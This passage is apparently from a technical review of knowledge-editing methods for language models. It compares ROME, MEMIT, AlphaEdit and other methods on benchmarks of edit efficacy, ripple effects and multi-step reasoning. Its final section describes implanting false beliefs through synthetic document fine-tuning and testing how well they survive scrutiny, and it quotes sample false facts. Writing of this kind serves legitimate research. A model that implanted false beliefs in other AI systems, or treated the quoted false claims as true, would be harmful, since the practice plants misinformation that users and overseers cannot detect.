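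### Thousands of edits with MEMIT

Small side effects accumulate over many edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that ROME works well in GPT-J for up to 10 successive edits and starts to degrade at 32. Their method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once and divides each one among several layers.

MEMIT also begins with an injection. For each fact, it finds a vector that produces the new answer when added to the hidden state at the last subject token in layer 8 of GPT-J. It then changes the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 so that together they add this vector. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of it. The program runs the model again, has layer 4 supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues upwards, so each layer contributes about the same amount. The change to each layer's matrix is

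$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the edited subjects, and the columns of $R$ are the required changes to their values. $C_0$ is a weighted version of $C$, and a larger weight protects old associations more. ROME stores its one new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows small errors in the new values to reduce errors elsewhere.

These are the results for GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits:

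| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

The first three scores each compare the probabilities of two words, so a model that had lost the facts entirely would score about 50% on each, as ROME does here. ROME's efficacy of 50.2% therefore doesn't mean that half the edits worked.

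MEMIT is less robust when the edits arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to edit 2,000 facts into GPT-J, one at a time. The neighbourhood score fell continuously, as it did with ROME, but the model took much longer to collapse.

### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this decline by restricting the directions in which $W$ can change. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, then construct a projection $P$ that removes every direction those keys use. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so the outputs for those keys stay the same. The update is

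$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,\big(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the formula also tries to protect, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the change small.

In the example, suppose that $K_0$ contains only the market's key. Then $P$ removes the first entry of a key and keeps the second. Without the term $I$, the update and the new matrix are

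$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle moves to $(0, 4)$ and the market stays at exactly $(4, 0)$. But this works only because the Space Needle has a feature of its own. If its key were $(2, 0)$, $P$ would remove all of it and no edit would be possible.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in groups of 100:

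| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

MEMIT's neighbourhood score in GPT-J is lower after 2,000 edits made in twenty rounds than after 10,000 edits made all at once. Repeated rounds seem to do more harm than a large number of edits.

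AlphaEdit does best, but its neighbourhood score in Llama 3 still drops by almost 22 points. The proof doesn't cover subjects whose keys use directions missing from the Wikipedia sample. It also assumes that some directions are completely unused, which is rarely true. In practice, Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if the keys use it very little (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$ below 0.01), so even the sampled facts are only approximately protected.

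### Beyond 3,000 edits

The original tests of AlphaEdit stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and continued testing up to 10,000. Each cell gives efficacy, then the neighbourhood score.

| Model | No edit | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
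| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models score close to chance. GPT-J recovers by 10,000, which is strange because another 5,000 edits shouldn't repair a model that the first 5,000 ruined. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The near-identical scores at 5,000 could also come from a fault in the test.

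General ability declined more gradually in their tests. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after about 5,000 edits. The model's ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also dropped sharply after that point. GPT-J's scores fell less, but on some of these tests they were already low before editing.

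AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B but 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. Qwen's neighbourhood score fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so the editor's vector may not have the intended size when it reaches the hidden state. Efficacy was also low in Phi-3, at 48.9%, but the unedited model scored 46.4%, which suggests that the test could barely distinguish true from false facts in Phi-3 even before editing.

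The edited models also produced incoherent text. Part of the problem was a bug in the text-generation code, and replacing that code helped the unedited models. But the edited models stayed incoherent, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether AlphaEdit or another bug was responsible. Scores based on the probabilities of two words wouldn't reveal this incoherence.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, looked for damage that the standard questions don't cover. They added random noise to the starting vectors of CounterFact prompts, ran GPT-2 XL on them before and after editing, and compared the last token's hidden states by cosine similarity. ROME scored 54.1, MEMIT 65.3 and AlphaEdit 67.7 (100 means no change). These figures probably overstate the harm, because the noisy prompts correspond to no real text and many may still be close enough to the edited fact that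 the hidden state ought to change. But the ranking matches the other tests.

### Two facts about one subject

Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, then edits it again to change the tower's architect. Both edits have almost the same key, because the key represents the name, and a matrix gives only one output for each input. The second edit therefore has to replace the vector that the first one stored, and its optimisation does not reward the model for still answering "Paris".

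Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, confirmed that this happens. They built a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each, and tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did considerably worse when all the edits were about one subject than when each was about a different one. The other three editors' performance hardly changed, but they were less effective to begin with. When the last edit in a series was about the same subject as the first, the first edit's score fell. In GPT-J, the cosine similarity between two keys for the same subject was close to 1.

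Making both edits at once doesn't solve the problem. If the edits assign different values to the same key, the least-squares solution is roughly the average of the two values, so each fact gets about half of its edit direction. AlphaEdit should make the conflict worse because it limits changes to the outputs for earlier keys, and the second edit has to change one of those outputs. Injection could add both edit directions at full strength, but the REMEDI experiments add only one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether the model's output would reflect both.

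### Weight edits as steering vectors

Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, describe weight editing as a form of steering. If an edit changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the MLP's output for a key $k$ changes from $u$ to

$$\hat{u} = u + \delta, \qquad \delta = \Delta W\,k$$

At the edited layer, the model then adds $\delta$ to the hidden state exactly as it would add a steering vector. For ROME, $\delta$ equals $g(k)(v_* - Wk_*)$, so its direction is the same for every token and only its strength varies.

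On this view, ROME and REMEDI differ mainly in what sets the strength. In REMEDI, a program sets it to 1 at the subject's name and 0 everywhere else, while in ROME the overlap between keys sets it. So a weight edit works without a program that looks for the name, but it also affects other subjects with similar keys.

Ma and colleagues also estimate how an edit affects the logit of a word $t$:

$$\Delta z(t) \approx \sum_{\ell} w_t^\top \delta_\ell$$

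Here $w_t$ is the vector that the model's output step uses for that word, and the sum runs over the edited layers. The estimate assumes that later layers pass $\delta$ along unchanged. This assumption fits ROME poorly, because attention has to carry the information from "Needle" to the last token of the prompt and transforms it on the way.

### Where to edit, and where an edit takes effect

ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J, a choice based on averaged causal tracing results. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. This can happen because a hidden state is a running sum, so any of several layers can add the same vector to it before attention heads read it. Meng and colleagues conjectured in the ROME paper that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. A successful edit therefore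 shows that a layer can supply the new fact, but not that the old fact was stored there.

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) divide the log-probability of a word into contributions from each attention and MLP block, then compare these contributions before and after successful edits by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and prompting. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, most of the increase in the new answer's log-probability comes from attention blocks in the middle-to-late layers, while attention and MLP blocks together suppress the old answer. ROME changes an MLP, but its effect appears mainly in later attention blocks, as expected if attention heads extract the attribute from the subject representation.

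Cao and colleagues then steer those later layers directly, with a method called MEGA. It collects hidden states for prompts with the old and new facts, compresses them to 512 dimensions, and learns a map from one set to the other. At run time, MEGA applies the map only if a detector classifies the input as concerning the edited fact, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The table shows the percentage of successes on 120 single edits from CounterFact.

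| Method | GPT-2 XL: same wording | GPT-2 XL: paraphrase | GPT-2 XL: unrelated facts | Llama 2 7B: same wording | Llama 2 7B: paraphrase | Llama 2 7B: unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 80 | 86 | 100 | 81 | 91 |
| MEMIT | 81 | 45 | 99 | 100 | 83 | 94 |
| MEGA | 99 | 93 | 87 | 99 | 91 | 89 |

MEGA generalizes to paraphrases better than either weight editor, while MEMIT is better at preserving unrelated facts. MEGA's score on unrelated facts depends partly on the detector, since the model behaves normally whenever the detector stays off. Cao and colleagues report the best layer range for each model and dataset. They haven't tested the method on many edits at once.

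### Persistence and reversal

A weight edit stays in the model's file and needs no extra code at run time. It suits a correction that every user should receive, such as the name of a company's new chief executive.

Owners can also undo a weight edit. A ROME update is one column multiplied by one row, so for GPT-J it takes about 20,000 numbers to store, and subtracting it restores the old matrix. Undoing one edit in a long series is less exact, because the editor calculated the later updates with the earlier one in place. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how someone without the original model can use the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify which layer it changed, and the edited matrix to identify which relation it changed.

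Injection is easier to switch on and off than a weight edit, since the program can skip the addition. It can also correct the model's use of facts that appear only in the prompt, which Hernandez and colleagues say weight editors can't do. For example, one text may describe a lawyer named Anita, and the next a different Anita who is a nurse. ROME averages its key over random contexts, so an edit for "Anita" would make every Anita a lawyer.

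Weight editors and REMEDI both need someone to supply the new fact in advance. CoRect is meant for cases where nobody has identified the right answer but a document in the prompt contains it. Ma and colleagues examined 500 questions on which such a document conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. CoRect runs the model with and without the document, picks the word that the document makes more likely, and cancels the part of each MLP's output that works against that word.

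## Whether the consequences of an edit follow

A new fact about one person usually implies facts about other people. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp". After learning this fact, a model should also answer that Johnny Depp's son is Jack and that Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter, is Jack's sister. It should also answer two-step questions, whether they name Jack ("What is the profession of Jack Depp's father?") or refer to him only through his mother ("Who is the father of Vanessa Paradis's son?").

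Cohen and colleagues call these further changes ripple effects. They follow more strictly than one feature of a noun follows from another. Two children of the same father must be siblings or half-siblings, whereas a metal olive is only likely to be shiny.

### When the subject's name is missing

An injection changes the hidden state at the last token of "Jack Depp", and only later tokens can attend to that state. In "The profession of Jack Depp's father is", the model can use the new fact when it processes the words after the name, so it might identify Johnny as Jack's father and then recall that Johnny is an actor. Jack's name doesn't appear in "Johnny Depp's son is", so the program has nowhere to add the vector and the model answers exactly as it did before. The same is true of the question about Vanessa Paradis.

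A prefix prompt doesn't have this gap, because every later token can attend to the sentence about Jack, whoever the question names. The model may still fail to use that sentence, and someone has to put the right sentence in the prompt. That is easy with one new fact, but with thousands, a program has to work out that a question about Paradis needs the sentence about Jack.

This argument is based on the mechanism, and the REMEDI experiments don't test it because their prompts all name the subject. They also don't test two possible ways round the problem. Someone could add a second vector at "Johnny Depp" that encodes having a son called Jack, but they would have to work out that consequence in advance. Or the model could reason in writing. Once it has written "Vanessa Paradis's son is Jack Depp", the name is in the text and the program can add the vector there.

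Weight editors such as ROME should have a similar weakness, because ROME ties the new fact to a key computed from the subject's name. Weight editors, unlike injection, have undergone several tests of this kind.

### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from the knowledge base Wikidata. It has 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that change randomly chosen facts, and 1,000 that change facts about popular subjects. Six criteria cover what should and shouldn't change after an edit. The examples below adapt them to the Depps, except the example for preservation, which needs a relation that can have several values.

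| Criterion | Example | Does the question name the edited subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Jack's sister is Lily-Rose; Johnny's son is Jack | Sometimes |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Jack's father | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The father of Vanessa Paradis's son | No |
| Subject aliasing | Jack's father, asked with Jack's full name | Under another name |
| Preservation | After Prince gains a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sister | Yes |
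| Relation specificity | Jack's mother stays the same | Yes |

They tested three weight editors: ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change of weights. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and GPT-NeoX. They compared the editors with a one-sentence prompt beginning "Imagine that", which they ran on LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and GPT-3. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts it needed, so a failure means that the model didn't draw the consequence of the new fact.

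The weight editors averaged between 38% and 66%. Across the three sets of edits, the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA. On the random edits, LLaMA scored 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% with ROME.

Prompting was weakest on logical generalisation, the criterion that includes sibling and reverse questions. GPT-3 scored 33.3% on it for recent facts, 69.0% for random ones and 31.0% for popular subjects, but at least 65.6% on each of the other five criteria. So a model may fail to draw an inference even when every token can attend to the fact. The low scores were partly due to GPT-3 often declining to answer. In a sample of 100 of its responses to such questions, 49% were answers like "unknown", compared with 28% for LLaMA.

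Not answering is at least a milder failure than inventing an answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of LLaMA's failures with each method. With the prompt, 71% were non-answers, 18% were wrong or unrelated text, and 11% repeated the old answer. With ROME, the figures were 45%, 34.5% and 20.5%.

One result doesn't fit the argument about names. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% on Compositionality I and 37.7% on Compositionality II, although questions of the second type never name the edited subject. ROME's change may also affect related names with similar keys, or the scoring may be too lenient, since an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the next 20 tokens. Later experiments found a much larger gap between questions that name the subject and questions that don't.

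### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on questions that chain two to four facts. In one example, the model must name the city where the employer of the creator of the film *WALL-E* has its headquarters. Before the edits, the answer is Emeryville, the home of Pixar. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the University of Glasgow, which employed him, to Beijing, so the answer becomes Beijing.

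Each question comes in three wordings, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. The table shows GPT-J's results on false facts, in per cent. For the last column, the prompt contained worked examples with step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original answers | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
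| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Models edited with MEMIT recalled nearly all the edited facts but answered only 7% of the questions that depended on them. Reasoning helped models edited with ROME the most, perhaps because writing out the intermediate step puts the edited subject's name into the text. On a second dataset, of real changes such as a new prime minister, models edited with ROME recalled every edited fact but answered 0.3% of the multi-step questions, or 11.3% with reasoning.

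Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, does not change the weights and keeps the edits in a searchable list. The model splits the question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. A search program then fetches the closest edit, and the model checks whether that edit contradicts the draft answer. With this method, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered 52.1%. When the list held the edits for all 3,000 questions, these figures fell to 14.2% and 30.9%. On questions about real changes, GPT-3.5's score fell only from 91.1% to 85.5%.

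Newer retrieval methods work better with long lists of edits. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, train a small classifier to pick the relevant edits, put those edits in the prompt, and make the first token of the old answer less likely. When edits from RippleEdits were applied one after another, their method averaged 98.2%, compared with 58.4% for AlphaEdit. These figures average scores for reliability, generality and locality, so they don't show which of the six kinds of consequence followed.

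#### Where in the chain the edit falls

MQuAKE's scores combine questions whose final answer is the newly written value with questions whose answer has to be derived from it. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) counts 1,852 instances of the first kind in the 3,000-question set. A model that just outputs a new value such as "Beijing" more often can pass some of these without following the chain of facts.

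*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) separates two-step questions by which step the edit changes. If the edit changes only the first step, the question names the edited subject. If it changes only the second, the question describes the subject without naming it, as "Vanessa Paradis's son" describes Jack. The paper's results for AlphaEdit are therefore the closest available test of the argument about names. The table gives AlphaEdit's accuracy on these questions, in per cent.

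| Edited step | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only (subject named) | 58 | 30 | 39 |
| Second only (subject not named) | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A weight edit tied to a name evidently does little when the name is absent. An injection tied to the same name should do no better, since nothing is injected without the name.

Plain fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. The fine-tuned model answers 81 to 89% of two-step questions correctly when the answer is the text it was trained to produce, but only about 30% when the new value is an intermediate step toward the answer. For example, after fine-tuning on "Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia", Qwen2.5 gave "Latvia" as the official language of the country where she holds citizenship.

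### Putting the new value where the next step looks for it

Shi traces that failure to the hidden state at the phrase describing the country. Fine-tuning does not move that state any closer to the model's usual representation of Latvia, so the second step still starts from Russia, even though the model can answer "Latvia" when asked directly.

To test this, Shi ran the model on the sentence "This is about Latvia", saved the hidden state at "Latvia", and used it to replace the hidden state at the phrase. This is a representation injection, although it replaces a hidden state instead of adding to it. It raised the fine-tuned Qwen2.5's score from between 21 and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%.

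With the same replacement but no weight edit, Qwen2.5 answered 68% of the chains correctly, Llama 3 57% and Qwen3 58%. Using their original facts, these models answered only 51%, 43% and 45% of the same chains. So injection can support a two-step inference well, but it has to happen early enough. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, injection worked best between layers 2 and 10 and failed in late layers. It also requires someone to know which phrase stands for the intermediate answer and what that answer is. REMEDI would instead add a vector at "Lipnitskaya", and the model would have to infer Latvia itself, which is harder.

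Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, trains the weights to produce the right hidden state without help. It adds a term to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\left(\frac{\|h - e\|}{\|e\|}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the edited model's hidden state at the last token of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and $e$ is the original model's hidden state at the same layer for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. The term shrinks as $h$ approaches $e$. Another term keeps the hidden state steady when the description names any of three other people instead.

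On 213 questions where the new value is an intermediate step toward the answer, LEGIBLE scored 71% in Qwen2.5, 62% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen3, while AlphaEdit scored 53, 46 and 48%. But LEGIBLE preserved only 66, 46 and 62% of facts about other subjects with the same relation, while AlphaEdit preserved at least 93%. The accuracy figures also depend on lenient scoring. When Shi rejected answers that named the intermediate or the old value, LEGIBLE's scores fell to between 45 and 53%, still above the models' scores with their own facts.

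*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) instead edits connected facts together. In Llama 3 8B, it reports relative gains of 6.3% over the next-best editor on two-step MQuAKE questions and 15.8% on four-step ones. But the editor receives every changed fact in the chain, and the scores measure only efficacy.

### Listing the consequences in advance

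Activation steering can work without the subject's name by changing the hidden state at a different token. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) changes it at the last token of the prompt, in the last layer. For each edit, a language model generates about 100 paraphrases of the fact and a few sentences that depend on it, such as "The son of the US president is" for an edit that changes the president. SAKE runs these sentences through the model being edited twice, once as they are and once after an instruction that supplies the new answer, to get a set of old hidden states and a set of new ones.

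SAKE then fits a linear map from the old set to the new one:

$$m(h) = Ah + b, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

$$A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the means of the old and new states, and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are their covariances, which describe how the states spread around the means. If both sets of states follow a normal distribution, this map turns the old distribution into the new one while moving the points as little as possible. In one dimension, it reduces to $m(h) = \mu_t + (\sigma_t/\sigma_s)(h - \mu_s)$. For example, if the old states have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the new ones have mean 6 and standard deviation 3, the map moves a state at 3 to 9. An ordinary steering vector, which adds only the difference between the means, would move it to 7.

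A scope detector controls when the map is applied. It measures how far the prompt's embedding, a vector that summarises its text, is from the centre of the embeddings of the sentences written for the edit. A question about Vanessa Paradis's son could therefore trigger the edit without naming Jack, if it resembles those sentences.

The results below are percentages for the popular subjects in RippleEdits. The steering vector is the difference between the hidden states for one old prompt and one new prompt.

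| Model | Method | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliases | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 38.6 | 16.7 | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Steering vector | 26.6 | 29.2 | 42.1 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 50.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 27.5 | 8.3 | 47.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Steering vector | 9.6 | 18.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | SAKE | 44.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 | 56.9 |

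This time ROME does much worse when the question leaves out the subject's name, as one would expect from how it works. The steering vector, which doesn't depend on the name, does somewhat better on those questions than on the others. The scores aren't comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues, who report at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting.

SAKE beats ROME throughout but still gets more than half of the two-step answers wrong in Llama 2. Unlike ROME, it also relies on a list, prepared in advance, of examples of what follows from the edit. Such examples aren't enough by themselves. When Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT the fact and ten of its implications as simultaneous edits in GPT-2 XL, it scored 20.7% on Compositionality I and zero on Compositionality II. They didn't include prompting, the simplest method, in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether SAKE would beat prompting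 on RippleEdits. They also acknowledge that SAKE doesn't address reverse relations and couldn't easily be extended to them.

### The reverse question

Even without editing, a language model that learns "A is the parent of B" in training often can't say whose child B is, a failure known as the reversal curse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, argue that the way a model represents relations causes this failure and also stops an edit from changing the facts that follow from it.

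One experiment used 27 small transformers, each with 206 million parameters, trained from scratch on synthetic text about 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten members, connected by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, the text omitted the father and mother relations, so the models had to infer them from the son and daughter relations. The models differed in their random starting weights and in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. All the models with weight decay below 1 failed on the missing relations, while some with higher weight decay also failed and others got them almost perfectly right.

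Kim and colleagues then looked for a matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$ that gives a score near 1 for true pairs and near 0 for false ones:

$$f_r(s, o) = s^\top M_r\, o$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are the hidden states for the two names. They call this structure bilinear, and it handles reversal automatically. The score is a single number, so it equals its own transpose:

$$s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s$$

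If $M_r$ picks out husbands, then $M_r^\top$ picks out wives. In the models that had overcome the reversal curse, such matrices picked the right person over 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with 33% for guessing within the family. Their transposes also worked for the reverse relations. In the models that hadn't overcome it, no matrix of this kind worked well.

The researchers tested editing by fine-tuning one MLP matrix on a single sentence that named a new husband for a married woman, and repeated this for 50 facts per model. Nearly every model learned the new sentence. Models with bilinear structure usually also changed the related facts, so that the woman became the new husband's wife and her children became his, while almost nothing else changed in the other models. Across models, the best score of the bilinear matrices predicted how well the consequences followed, with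 $R^2 = 0.939$.

This is a correlation in tiny models with very tidy data, and the right amount of weight decay could have produced both the structure and the better edits. Kim and colleagues say they haven't checked whether large pretrained models have such structure. Even if those models do, the structure probably wouldn't help an injection with the reverse question, because that question doesn't contain Jack's name. Changing the weights can help because it also changes how the model processes other names.

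### Models that reason before answering

If a missing name is the main obstacle, models that write out long reasoning should do better, since they will usually name the intermediate subject. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and found that reasoning often made things worse. These are their results on MQuAKE's false facts, in per cent:

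| Method | Direct question: no reasoning | Direct question: with reasoning | Multi-step: no reasoning | Multi-step: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 99.3 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Multi-step training, answers only | 98.6 | 72.3 | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step training, with reasoning | – | 97.9 | – | 83.0 |

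Reasoning more than doubled ROME's score on multi-step questions in GPT-J, but it lowers the score in Qwen3. When Qwen3 reasons, ROME and AlphaEdit lose most of their effect even on the edited fact itself (second column). This suggests that the score falls because naming the subject on the way to an answer no longer brings up the new value.

Part of the problem is that reasoning lets the model detect a conflict between the edit and its training. In one case, Qwen3 recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional, and reverted to what it had learned in training. Implausibility can't be the whole explanation, because on realistic updates, such as a new head of government, AlphaEdit's success on direct questions fell even further, from 96.5% to 17.5%.

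Gao and colleagues' method, in the last two rows, starts from a prompt. They turn each new fact into a short news story and have the model write questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. The model answers these with the story in its context, and they train a copy of it to give the same answers, mostly without the story. For realistic updates, training on the answers alone was enough, and the model got 94.4% of multi-step questions right when it reasoned. For false facts, it also had to be trained on the written reasoning. A similar pattern held in Llama 3.1 70B, but reasoning lowered its score less. After training on answers alone, it scored 84.8% on the false facts without reasoning and 78.3% with it.

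## Whether an implanted fact survives challenge

When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it often dismissed an edited fact as fictional and went back to what it had learned in training. A model can therefore give the edited fact when asked directly, yet abandon it when it has a reason to doubt it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted false claims in language models, then told the models to distrust what they had learned, asked them to find mistakes in text that repeated the claims, and had a second model argue against the claims. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

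These tests measure belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. It has three parts:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that concern it only indirectly.
- Robustness: the fact withstands the model's own scrutiny and direct objections.
- Internal representation: the hidden states for statements of the fact resemble those for true statements.

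### Twenty-four false stories

The main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 24 false facts, which fall into four classes by plausibility. The knowledge cutoff is the date the model's training text ends.

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
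| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious class, which is the hardest to implant.

Each fact comes with a story of one or more paragraphs about a world where it is true. The cake story also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Such details make the claim more believable and specify some of its consequences. For example, a story in which gravity follows an inverse cube law can explain whether the year is still the same length.

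Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a story. The first was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (text placed before the conversation) meant to be as persuasive as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best when the model was shown the true and false stories together and had to choose between them. The second was AlphaEdit, the weight editor that avoids directions used by known facts.

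The third was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model writes 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treat the story as true. Llama then trains on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents average about 500 tokens, and generating the roughly 20 million tokens for each fact costs about $80. Each document opens with a tag that the model doesn't learn to predict. Together, the tag and the web pages make the trained model much less likely to bring up the implanted topic in unrelated conversations.

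### Using the fact without a reminder

Three kinds of question test generality. Downstream tasks are practical requests, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications cover topics that hotter ovens would affect, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. Fermi estimates are rough calculations, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judges whether each answer fits the false story or the truth, and the scores exclude ambiguous answers.

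Prompting and SDF both did well on all three, except that they did worse on practical tasks involving egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed. In one story, an invented researcher discovers that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the prompted and SDF models both cited that researcher, while the AlphaEdit model used only the Fibonacci price levels that real traders already know.

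SDF's success is more surprising than prompting's because a prompted model has the story in its context for every question, while an SDF model has to retrieve it from its weights, even when the question doesn't mention the fact. The variety of the documents seems to make this possible. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on the same number of paraphrases of the story, it answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less when answering indirect ones.

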